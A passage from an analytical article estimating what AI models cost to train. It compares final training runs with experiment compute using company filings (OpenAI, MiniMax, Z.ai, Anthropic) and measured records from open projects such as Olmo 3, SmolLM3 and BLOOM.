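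The $534,700 covers one "full RL run", so it also leaves out earlier failures in the work on reinforcement learning (RL). In early experiments GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used, did not produce long chains of reasoning. MiniMax ran ablations and traced the problem to a step that discards unusually large updates. These updates often concerned rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which a model uses when it goes back to check its work. MiniMax then designed a replacement, CISPO, and trained Qwen2.5-32B with it and with two existing methods to compare them. It also found that its software for generating answers and its software for training computed slightly different numbers, which kept rewards from rising, and it had to fix this before the full run.

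MiniMax usually gives the figure as the cost of reinforcement learning, but one passage of the paper calls the three weeks "the complete training cycle". A reader who saw only that passage could easily mistake half a million dollars for the cost of the whole model. MiniMax also had a reason to single out this stage, because the paper's main claim is that M1's attention design and CISPO make reinforcement learning cheap, and a low price for that stage helps promote both.

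### Kimi K2 Thinking's $4.6 million

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CNBC, citing an unnamed source, reported that it had cost $4.6 million to train. Five days later, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, answered a question about the figure on Reddit. He said that it was "not an official number" and that the training cost was hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2 'Isn't Official'*).

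The unofficial $4.6 million figure could still be right. Moonshot's team said it used H800s, and at $2 an hour, $4.6 million would pay for 2.3 million H800-hours. That is a plausible size for a final training run, and a little less than V3's pre-training took. But Yang did not say whether the figure was too low or too high, or which stages it covered.

His remark about research reveals that he uses "training cost" more broadly than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek could give an exact number for V3 because it excluded experiments. Yang included them and said he could not give one. "A major part" does not narrow the amount down much. If experiments make up a share s of the total, then

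total cost = cost of everything else ÷ (1 − s)

If the final run cost $4.6 million and everything else was research, the total would be $7.7 million with a research share of 40%, $11.5 million at 60%, and $23 million at 80%. Yang could have called any of these shares a major part.

Moonshot stood to gain from a figure lower than DeepSeek's, so Yang's refusal to endorse it is credible. Lv reported his reply but still wrote in the next paragraph that $4.6 million would be less than the training cost of DeepSeek-V3 or OpenAI's GPT-3.

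### DeepSeek-V4, without a cost table

In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. DeepSeek had included a cost table in the introduction to its V3 report. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no such table, and the table of contents has no section on cost. DeepSeek describes the pre-training set-up in detail, including learning rates and batch sizes, but gives no chip count or GPU-hours in that description.

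It does give parameters and token counts, from which outsiders can still estimate the arithmetic. The last column below shows how many H800-hours each pre-training run would have taken at V3's speed:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | FLOP | H800-hours at V3's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 million |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.0 million |
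| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 7.9 million |

For the two V4 models together, this comes to 9.9 million GPU-hours, or about $20 million at $2 an hour. A V3-style headline figure for V4 might have been similar. But $20 million is a poor estimate of what DeepSeek spent, because V4 has a different attention design and DeepSeek may not have trained it on H800s.

Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here* noted that DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it had used for training. Huawei announced that machines built on its Ascend 950 chips would support V4, but this support is for running the finished model. DeepSeek's engineers report testing part of V4's software on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but the speed-ups they give are for generating text and do not show which chips DeepSeek used to train the model.

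DeepSeek might have left out the cost figure because it was high, because the choice of chips was politically awkward, or because it did not want a repeat of January 2025. The omission is consistent with all three explanations, so it is weak evidence for any of them.

DeepSeek was more open about technical trouble. V3's training never had to return to an earlier saved state. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company reports "notable instability challenges" and writes that returning to a saved state helped only temporarily, because the jumps in error recurred. Each return discards the training done since the save. V4-Pro processed up to 94.4 million tokens per step, so going back 1,000 steps would waste about 0.3% of its pre-training, or about 22,000 H800-hours at V3's speed. A hundred such returns would waste nearly as much compute as V3's whole pre-training used, though a handful would waste little.

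DeepSeek may have had a larger failure before that. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates reporting by Zhou Xinyu of the Chinese outlet 36Kr, who wrote that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025. Zhou also attributed V4's late arrival partly to moving DeepSeek's training framework from Nvidia chips to Huawei's. This is a journalist's account, and it gives no GPU-hours. If it is correct, a table on the V3 model would have left out the computing lost in the failure and any test runs for the move.

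V4 also benefited from computing that DeepSeek had done for V3. DeepSeek kept V3's method of predicting an extra token "without modification" because it had already validated the method in V3, so it did not have to repeat the paired runs that tested it. Other parts of V4 required new experiments. DeepSeek tried a known way of widening the connections between a model's layers, found that training often became unstable when it stacked many layers, and developed a more stable version, which it described in a separate paper.

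For V4's post-training, DeepSeek made a separate expert model for each of several fields, as it had for V3, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. If DeepSeek ever publishes a cost for V4, the total will depend partly on whether it counts the experts as part of the final training run or as preparation for it.

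## The final run's share of research spending in company accounts

A developer can leave the cost table out of a technical report, as DeepSeek did for V4, but if it sells shares to the public it has to tell investors how much it spends. Outsiders can then compare its spending on computing for research and development (R&D) with an estimate of what its final training runs cost. The result is the final-run share:

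final-run share = spending on final training runs ÷ all spending on R&D compute in a matching period

Research spending outside the final run pays for the rest of development, including models that the company never releases. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the final run's share for OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) then did the same for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers newly listed in Hong Kong.

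| Company and period | R&D compute | Final runs | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |

All three companies spent most of their R&D compute budget on things other than the final training runs of released models, though the exact percentages are much less certain.

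### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's spending figures come from documents it shared with investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw. They put the year's computing costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for answering users and $1 billion for research, with the research cost amortised over "multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI may have spent more than $1 billion on research computing in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training, for a total of $5 billion, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research.

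The final run's share stays close to a tenth under other assumptions. Without the doubling, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%. With a three-year schedule, research spending would be $3 billion and the share 8%. Even with a two-year schedule, doubling probably overstates research spending, because the 2024 accounts would also include half of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2023. If OpenAI spent $0.5 billion in 2023 (an invented figure), its 2024 research spending would be $1.5 billion and the share 10.7%.

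Most of the $480 million is the cost of one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the size of its cluster and the length of the run than about the FLOP it took, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It therefore estimated the cost directly:

cost = number of chips × days × 24 × price per GPU-hour

| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
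|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run in days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The percentiles mean that Epoch AI saw a one-in-ten chance that the true value was below the low figure, and the same chance that it was above the high one. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per GPU-hour. Multiplying these gives 185 million GPU-hours, 66 times as many as in DeepSeek-V3's cost table, and a cost of about $390 million. Using all three low figures gives $130 million and using all three high ones gives $1.2 billion, but it would be a coincidence if every input were wrong in the same direction. If the inputs vary independently, there is an 80% chance that the cost was between about $200 million and $750 million.

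For OpenAI's other models, Epoch AI started from ranges of training compute. It gave GPT-4o, the company's main model in 2024, between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. For Sora Turbo, which generates video, the top of the range was a hundred times the bottom. It assumed that the extra training for each of the first reasoning models, such as o1, took 1% to 30% as much compute as the model it was built on. These guesses are loose, but at the middle of the ranges, all the models apart from GPT-4.5 together account for only about $90 million.

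The estimate therefore depends heavily on when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Epoch AI counted models released through March 2025 to allow for the delay between training and release, and GPT-4.5 came out that February. If OpenAI had waited until April, the same method would have given a final-run share of about 2%, even with no change in what OpenAI did or spent in 2024.

The investor documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI checked them against OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion. Press reports said the company was losing a lot of money, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion, which is consistent with a computing bill of about $6 billion. OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips in 2024 and rented them from cloud companies, so this bill should cover nearly all the computing it used.

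### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, went public in January 2026, and their prospectuses state how much they spent on R&D compute. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, according to Denain and Wu's conversion from yuan.

A company pays for the computing behind a model months before the model comes out. Denain and Wu therefore compared each year of spending with the models released in a year that began one quarter later. Those were the models released in 2025 for MiniMax and from October 2024 to September 2025 for Z.ai. The length of the delay affects the estimated share when a company's spending is growing. If MiniMax's spending were doubling every year, assuming a delay of two quarters instead of one would mean comparing the same models with 16% less spending, and the share would rise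 from 22.6% to about 27%.

The prospectuses do not cover the other half of the calculation, the cost of the final runs. Both companies have published most of their models in enough detail for outsiders to estimate the FLOP, and Denain and Wu turned these estimates into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second, so multiplying it by 3,600 gives FLOP per hour. They assumed that both companies trained on H800s, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. For MiniMax-M2, the only model in their sample trained in 8-bit arithmetic, they used a peak of 1,513 trillion.

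DeepSeek-V3 makes a good worked example, because DeepSeek published the answer. Its pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in mostly 8-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu allow a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, with a middle value of about 23%. The formula gives

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (1.513 × 10^15 × 0.23 × 3,600) ≈ 2.6 million GPU-hours

or $5.6 million at $2.12 an hour. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million hours and $5.3 million. This agreement does not test the method independently, since Epoch AI's earlier analysis of R1 had used DeepSeek's hours to work out a utilisation of 23%. For MiniMax and Z.ai, nobody outside knows the true utilisation.

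Denain and Wu handled the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. It calculated the share 50,000 times, each time drawing a utilisation, a price between roughly $1.50 and $3, and any missing FLOP counts at random from their likely ranges. The spread of the results indicates how far off the estimate could be. In each repetition, Denain and Wu applied the same utilisation and price to every model because they thought these depended mostly on the market and the period. If they had drawn new values for each model, high and low errors would have partly cancelled, and the final ranges would have been too narrow.

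Even when the number of FLOP in a run is known, as for V3's pre-training, uncertainty about utilisation and price alone gives an 80% range for its cost of about $3.2 million to $9.7 million, a factor of 1.7 in each direction. Applying the same factor to the final runs' share of R&D compute spending gives 13% to 39% for MiniMax and 7% to 21% for Z.ai. For that share to reach half, MiniMax's final runs must have cost 2.2 times the central estimate, and Z.ai's about four times.

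MiniMax's share is also uncertain because the company did not disclose enough about Hailuo 02, its video model, to estimate the training FLOP well. Denain and Wu put the cost of its final run at a median of $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They considered this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training their most important products. That is a weak check, since a product can earn a lot after a cheap training run. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million and the other models matched their central estimates, final runs would make up nearly half of the $141 million.

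Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for the rest of the company, because the $141 million still includes research on Hailuo. If Hailuo took the same share of R&D compute as it did of revenue, about $95 million would remain for the rest of the company, whose share would then be 18%. The published numbers for Hailuo also don't quite agree. Denain and Wu call $18 million about 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute, which implies a total of $45 million, but 22.6% of $141 million is $32 million.

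They also give two different ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating text. The range is 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The middle of the appendix's range is about a third of the middle of the main text's, so using it would make the estimated cost of a reinforcement-learning run about three times as high. The discrepancy probably matters little for MiniMax. The company priced the full reinforcement-learning run for M1 at $534,700, less than 2% of its estimated final-run spending for the year, and tripling that would raise the final-run share by under one percentage point. The choice of range would matter more for a model with much more reinforcement learning.

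### From dollars to computing

These shares measure spending, and experiments usually get less computing out of a dollar than a final run does. Chips wait between small jobs, jobs fail, and engineers stop to find errors, while in a final run the engineers work hard to keep every chip busy. As Denain and Wu point out, R&D spending could therefore buy fewer FLOP than the same spending on a final run. If s is the final-run share in dollars, and a dollar of final-run spending buys r times as many FLOP as a dollar spent on other R&D, then

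final-run share in FLOP = r × s ÷ (r × s + 1 − s)

Denain and Wu do not estimate r, the ratio of the computing a dollar buys in final runs to what it buys in experiments. If r were 2, final runs would go from 9.6% of spending to 18% of computing at OpenAI, from 12.3% to 22% at Z.ai, and from 22.6% to 37% at MiniMax. They would still account for less than half of the computing, but the dollar shares would overstate how much of it went into experiments.

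Some of the spending outside final runs paid for research on later models, and some went to failed projects. This may be why the shares are lower than some earlier estimates for individual models suggest. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 2.2 times the compute of its final run, a final-run share of 45%. Lambert guessed that V3's experiments alone took two to four times the compute of its final run, which gives a share of 20% to 33%. MiniMax's share falls within Lambert's range, while those of OpenAI and Z.ai are well below it. Those two companies may have run more experiments for each model than Lambert guessed, or their budgets may include a lot of work on later models.

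Z.ai's true share is probably lower than the estimated 12.3%. Its prospectus reports the fees it paid to outside computing services for R&D, but has no separate figure for R&D on its own hardware. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of Z.ai's final runs from the FLOP they used, so their estimate includes any runs on the company's own chips. If R&D computing on those chips was worth 20% of the fees, the share would fall to about 10%. Z.ai appears to rely mainly on outside services, so the correction may be small. MiniMax rents all of its R&D compute, so its share does not need this correction.

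Denain and Wu also left out models that a company trained and sold to customers without releasing them publicly. Counting these models would raise the share, but Denain and Wu expected the effect to be small because they thought the companies had either released their largest models or made the private ones by giving public models a little extra training.

### Do followers have a higher share?

A developer behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and may therefore need fewer experiments. If so, final runs should take up a larger share of its R&D compute than at a leading company. Denain and Wu tested this on their three companies. OpenAI was at the frontier in 2024 and spent more than twenty times as much on R&D compute as either of the two Chinese companies, so its share should be the lowest of the three.

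MiniMax fits the prediction, with a final-run share of 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu add that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Z.ai, at 12.3%, is only slightly above OpenAI. It may also have learned from Claude, since Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu put little weight on this, because GLM-5 could have learned to do this from AI-generated text on the web.

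The gap between the companies also depends on two uncertain choices. OpenAI's share is 12% if its research spending is not doubled, and MiniMax's is 12.2% if Hailuo is excluded. With both changes, all three companies have almost the same share. Neither change is clearly right, but the uncertainty is large enough that Denain and Wu consider the test inconclusive. The comparison between MiniMax and Z.ai is slightly more reliable than either company's comparison with OpenAI, because an error in the assumed price or utilisation would probably affect both Chinese companies in the same direction, whereas Epoch AI estimated most of OpenAI's final-run spending by another method.

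Even with precise numbers for a dozen companies, the final run's share of research spending might not reflect much of what a follower saves. Suppose a follower needs only a tenth of the leader's experiments and, because it copied a more efficient design, only a tenth of the leader's final-run compute. It saves 90% on both, but its final-run share is the same as the leader's. MiniMax spent about $109 million on R&D compute outside its final runs, one fortieth of what OpenAI spent. Some of that difference may come from learning from others and some from building smaller or weaker models, and the share doesn't show how much comes from each. A better test would compare what different companies spent to reach the same level of performance.

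Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* draws a firmer conclusion from the same figures. It argues that learning from the leaders has not been enough to remove the cost of experiments, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. For every dollar spent on final runs, MiniMax spent $3.40 on other R&D compute and Z.ai spent $7.10. These figures are good evidence against the idea that a follower can skip nearly all experiments, although some of the money went on other work, such as data generation. They don't show how many more experiments the two companies would have needed without the leaders' results.

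### Share listings since January 2026

Denain and Wu hoped that listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would supply more data. Anthropic's prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), followed on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the compute spending as follows:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
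| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last two rows are the outlet's own estimates. Training, research and internal use rose from about half of Anthropic's compute spending to two thirds. That row combines final runs with experiments and the company's everyday use of Claude, so the final runs' share can't be calculated from it. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its compute as one resource shared by all workloads and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. If final runs made up half of the $5.93 billion, Anthropic would have spent about $3 billion on them in six months, six times what Epoch AI estimates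 OpenAI spent on final runs in all of 2024.

Anthropic pays different prices for different computing capacity, which makes it harder to infer from its spending how much computing it did. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports, from an amended filing, that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to $5 billion of capacity rented at short notice, which was much more expensive than capacity under its long contracts. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) notes that the company manages all its chips as a single pool. Two experiments that use the same chips for the same number of hours could therefore have quite different costs, depending on which contract the accountants assign them to.

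The filing also suggests how far leaked figures can be from final ones. Epoch AI had earlier put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, using reporting by The Information that was based on the company's projections in December 2025. The filing lists operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), a Reuters story published by Business Standard. That total is 30% higher than Epoch AI's, though part of the gap may come from costs, such as depreciation, that Epoch AI's figure did not include. Epoch AI's numbers for OpenAI in 2024 also rest on leaked projections. If OpenAI's true R&D compute spending was 30% higher than Epoch AI assumed, the final run's share would be 7.4%.

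OpenAI has not published a prospectus, because it filed for a listing confidentially and then postponed it to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). However, its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that they show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, and that OpenAI paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. That half would be about $17 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at around $50 billion, roughly triple that of 2025, which also implies about $17 billion for 2025. The match may be partly luck, since Microsoft may not be OpenAI's only supplier. Neither figure separates final runs from research, so the 2024 estimate is still the only one of OpenAI's final-run share,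 and the company's compute budget has grown several times over since then.

SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, differs from the others because it owns large clusters. In its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the company describes training Grok 5 on its Colossus II cluster while renting out part of its capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to Colossus and Colossus II. When SpaceX trains its own models on these chips, its accounts do not record the rent it gives up as an expense.

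Company accounts do show depreciation, the part of a chip's purchase price that accountants charge to each year of its expected life. High-Flyer's A100 cluster cost about $155 million in 2021. If the fund spread this evenly over five years, the annual charge would be $31 million, about as much as MiniMax spent on all its final runs in 2025. From the sixth year on, the charge would be zero, even if DeepSeek still used the chips. The charge would fall on High-Flyer, which bought the chips, unless the fund billed DeepSeek for using them.

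A chip stockpile can therefore make a company's final-run share look too high. Suppose a hypothetical developer rents $10 million of computing for its final run and $10 million for experiments, and does another $30 million worth of experiments on old chips that its parent company has paid off. The final run would make up 50% of the developer's compute bills but only 20% of the value of all the computing the developer used.

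## Measured experiment costs in open model projects

Company accounts combine the research behind one model with the company's other work. A few developers of open models have published how much computing a single model or family took, including the experiments, so outsiders don't have to infer the cost. The most detailed record is for Olmo 3, which Lambert's institute, Ai2, released in late 2025 in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in a Think version, which reasons step by step, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

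### Olmo 3's 56 days

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million as an example of how training costs are usually reported, but gives elapsed time instead. The 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. That is 1.38 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at the paper's rate of $2 an hour.

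| Stage | Time | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.5 days, then 35 days | 512, then 1,024 |
| Mid-training, on a smaller set of selected data | 1.5 days | Two runs on 512 each |
| Context extension | 1 day | 1,024 |
| Post-training | 9 days | Varied |

Elapsed time includes delays that a calculation from FLOP would miss. Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens would take 780,000 GPU-hours at the speed Ettinger and colleagues give, 1,960 tokens a second per chip. The times in the table add up to 977,000 GPU-hours, so crashes, restarts and slow stretches took up about a fifth of the chip time. Ai2 also lost at least one of roughly five days of reinforcement learning to instability.

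The 56 days include some experiments, because Ai2 chose its post-training settings by trying several. To fine-tune the model on example answers, the engineers tested four learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. Each test ran on 256 chips for 36 hours:

4 × 256 × 36 = 36,864 GPU-hours

This sweep cost about $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour and accounts for 2.7% of the 1.38 million GPU-hours. Ai2's later records list two fine-tuning runs of about 9,000 GPU-hours each, which the engineers merged into one model. Those appear to be two of the sweep's four runs, so roughly half its compute went into the released model and was not experimental overhead.

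Much more of the experimenting happened before the 56 days began. *Olmo 3* explains in a footnote that Ai2 developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the larger model. The $2.75 million excludes that earlier work, much as DeepSeek's cost table for V3 excludes its earlier experiments.

### The rest of Olmo 3's computing

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the GPU-hours for the whole Olmo 3 family and measured the chips' power use at intervals of less than a second. They separated the final runs from development, in which they include searches for good settings, failed runs, tests of data mixtures and ablations. In thousands of GPU-hours, their totals are:

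| Stage | Final runs | Development | Development ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,285 | 2,790 | 2.2 |
| Mid-training, context extension and data mixtures | 62 | 2,419 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 21 | 278 | 13 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 2 | 65 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115 | 1,297 | 11 |
| Total | 1,485 | 6,850 | 4.6 |

Development took 82% of the GPU-hours. On a cluster of 1,024 H100s, it would have taken about nine months. At $2 an hour, all the computing in the table would cost $16.7 million, six times the published $2.75 million. The gap is this large partly because the experiments served four models, while the $2.75 million covers one. The final runs for all four come to $2.97 million, and the $16.7 million total is still 5.6 times that.

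Mid-training has the highest ratio because each final run was short and Ai2 had many possible data sources to choose from. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the engineers tested sources individually and then in complete mixtures, checking both the resulting model and how well it responded to post-training.

The power measurements also suggest that Ai2 kept its chips nearly as busy during experiments as during final runs, though Denain and Wu thought experiments might use chips less efficiently. Development used 82.2% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours and 80.9% of its GPU energy, so chips drew about 8% less power on average during development than during final runs. The gap would probably be larger if the chips had often been idle during experiments, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. In reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time and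 drew 130 to 220 watts, compared with more than 600 in pre-training.

The gap in useful arithmetic was probably wider, because generating text usually involves far fewer FLOP than pre-training at about the same power draw, and it made up 12% of development hours but only 5% of final-run hours. GPU-hours also exclude time when chips had no job.

Ai2 did some of the work on chips outside its own cluster, so even a complete log of that cluster would not include it. It used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD chips, to generate training data and to remove problems too easy to be useful in reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues report these hours separately because an hour on Frontier's chips is not equal to an hour on an H100. They estimate that the Frontier work used slightly more electricity than all the final runs combined.

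### SmolLM3

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained SmolLM3 to be small enough for a phone. The model has 3 billion parameters, and its training data came to 11 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives this account of the computing:

| Work | Chips | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Pre-training ablations | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
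| Mid-training ablations | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3, then 4 | 46,080 |
| Total | | | 437,760 |

Ablations, the restart and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, which is 37% of the total, or 0.58 GPU-hours for every GPU-hour of the main run. The text beside the table gives 20 days of pre-training ablations instead of 15, which would raise the ratio from 0.58 to 0.67.

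The team ran more than 100 ablations, so the average was at most about 1,150 GPU-hours per ablation. For the smaller ones, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100s about a day and a half, or roughly 300 GPU-hours. For the larger ones, they trained the full 3-billion-parameter design on 100 billion tokens, which would take about 2,500 GPU-hours at the main run's speed.

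The table also gives the compute used by a failed run, which developers rarely report. An unexpected problem at full scale forced the engineers to start again after 1 trillion tokens. The entry includes three days on 384 chips, enough to cover 1.1 trillion tokens at the main run's speed, so that part is probably the abandoned attempt. It used 27,648 GPU-hours, a tenth of what the successful run took.

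Hugging Face's total leaves out the cost of post-training and of SmolLM2, the smaller predecessor that gave the team a working recipe for English text.

### Earlier records

Ai2 had measured its experiments before Olmo 3. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) covered several earlier OLMo models in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. They recorded the GPU power of one server throughout each run, multiplied it by the number of servers, and added 12% to 20% for cooling and other data-centre overhead. Their figures are a lower bound because they did not measure the power used by the rest of each server.

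Ai2 used 459 megawatt-hours across 813 development runs and 913 megawatt-hours for final training. Development therefore used about half as much energy as final training, or about a third of the combined total. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* later misstates this result as about 50% of total compute.

Development accounted for 41% of GPU-hours, or 680,000 of 1.65 million. But the GPU-hour and energy figures do not seem to cover the same runs. If the remaining 970,000 GPU-hours had used 913 megawatt-hours, each chip would have averaged 0.94 kilowatts, but an H100 at full power draws only 0.84 kilowatts, including overhead. The most likely explanation is that the GPU-hours leave out a model trained on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. Without that model, development's share of the energy rises to 38%.

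The result also depends on which runs count as final. The 913 megawatt-hours include six models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. If those models count as development, development's share of the total energy rises from 33% to 40%.

An older record comes from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022. BigScience, a project of more than a thousand researchers, trained it on a French public supercomputer. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, report that the final run took 1.08 million A100-hours, after months of smaller experiments with different sizes and architectures. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, attributes about 37% of the emissions from the project's computing to the final run. The other 63% came from intermediate training runs, evaluation and similar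 work. Some of that work may have contributed little to BLOOM itself.

### Comparing the ratios

| Project | Measured in | Other computing ÷ final runs | Final runs' share | What the other computing includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Emissions | 1.7 | 37% | Intermediate runs and evaluation across the BigScience project |
| OLMo models in the 2025 study | Energy | 0.5 | 67% | 813 runs to choose settings, data and training recipes, but not the six unreleased models |
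| SmolLM3 | GPU-hours | 0.58 | 63% | Pre-training and mid-training ablations, a restart and debugging, but no post-training |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 4.6 | 18% | Experiments and failed runs at every stage |
| Olmo 3, with data generation | Energy | 5.3 | 16% | As above, plus the work on Frontier |

Development's share of Ai2's compute rose from 41% in the 2025 study to 82% for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to a longer training process, since every added stage needs its own experiments. Their figures only partly support this. Without fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, development would still account for 79% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours. The 2025 study already included experiments on data mixtures and mid-training, so the new post-training stages explain little of the rise. Either Ai2 experimented much more for each hour of final training, or it kept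 a more complete count the second time.

Olmo 3 also fits Lambert's guess of two to four times for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training experiments. Its ratio was 2.2 for pre-training alone and 3.9 with mid-training included. Lambert worked on Olmo 3, which was his institute's next project after he made the guess, and it is still unclear whether DeepSeek works in the same way.

### Would larger laboratories have similar ratios?

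The ratio of development compute to final-run compute is higher when the final run is small. Ai2 used 6.85 million GPU-hours for development, 4.6 times as many as for its final runs. If the same development had preceded final runs ten times as large, the ratio would have been 0.46. Developers of large models can keep this ratio low by testing ideas on much smaller models. According to Hugging Face, Moonshot ran some of the ablations for Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, on a model that uses 0.5 billion.

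Ai2 also experiments on small models, and it designed a set of tests for experiments with up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, the largest of these experiments takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.06% of the compute for pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model. Models this small often do no better than chance on tests of mathematics and programming, so Ai2 had to find other measures to show which version was improving.

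Small experiments aren't always enough, however. Hugging Face's engineers found that they could safely reject a change that hurt a small model, but a change that helped needed a longer test, preferably on something closer to the final model. DeepSeek ran some of its tests for V3 on models a third of V3's size. The cost of experiments therefore rises with the size of the final run, though probably less than proportionally.

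Open projects often experiment less than frontier laboratories. Olmo 3 keeps most of OLMo 2's architecture and settings, and SmolLM3 follows the design of Meta's Llama models. Hugging Face recommends building on a proven design because other organisations have already found and fixed many of its faults.

Those organisations paid for the experiments, and even a single published study can take a lot of compute. For *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), researchers trained 26 models to learn how architecture affects a model's ability to handle long inputs. Excluding initial experiments, this took about 170,000 H100-hours, more than all of SmolLM3's ablations and debugging. They released the models for others to reuse, but a laboratory trying out an unpublished design would have to do such work itself.

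These effects work in opposite directions, and the open projects' records do not show which is larger. Morrison and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's 82% falls within the 77% to 90% range that Denain and Wu's estimates imply for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The agreement is encouraging, but the companies' figures are in dollars and include research for later models, while Ai2 counted GPU-hours for one model family.

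The pre-training and mid-training records are the most relevant to DeepSeek-V3, because it had very little post-training. In these records, the compute used for experiments ranges from about half that of the final run, in Ai2's 2025 study, to nearly four times that of the final run, for Olmo 3.

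## What it cost to develop the techniques inside efficient models

Ai2 and Hugging Face mostly built on designs that others had already tested, so their records reveal little about the cost of inventing a new one. DeepSeek invented several of the techniques in V3. If such work takes an enormous amount of computing, a developer without a large stockpile of chips could not have made V3, even with $5.576 million to spend on the final run.

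### A catalogue of 36 techniques

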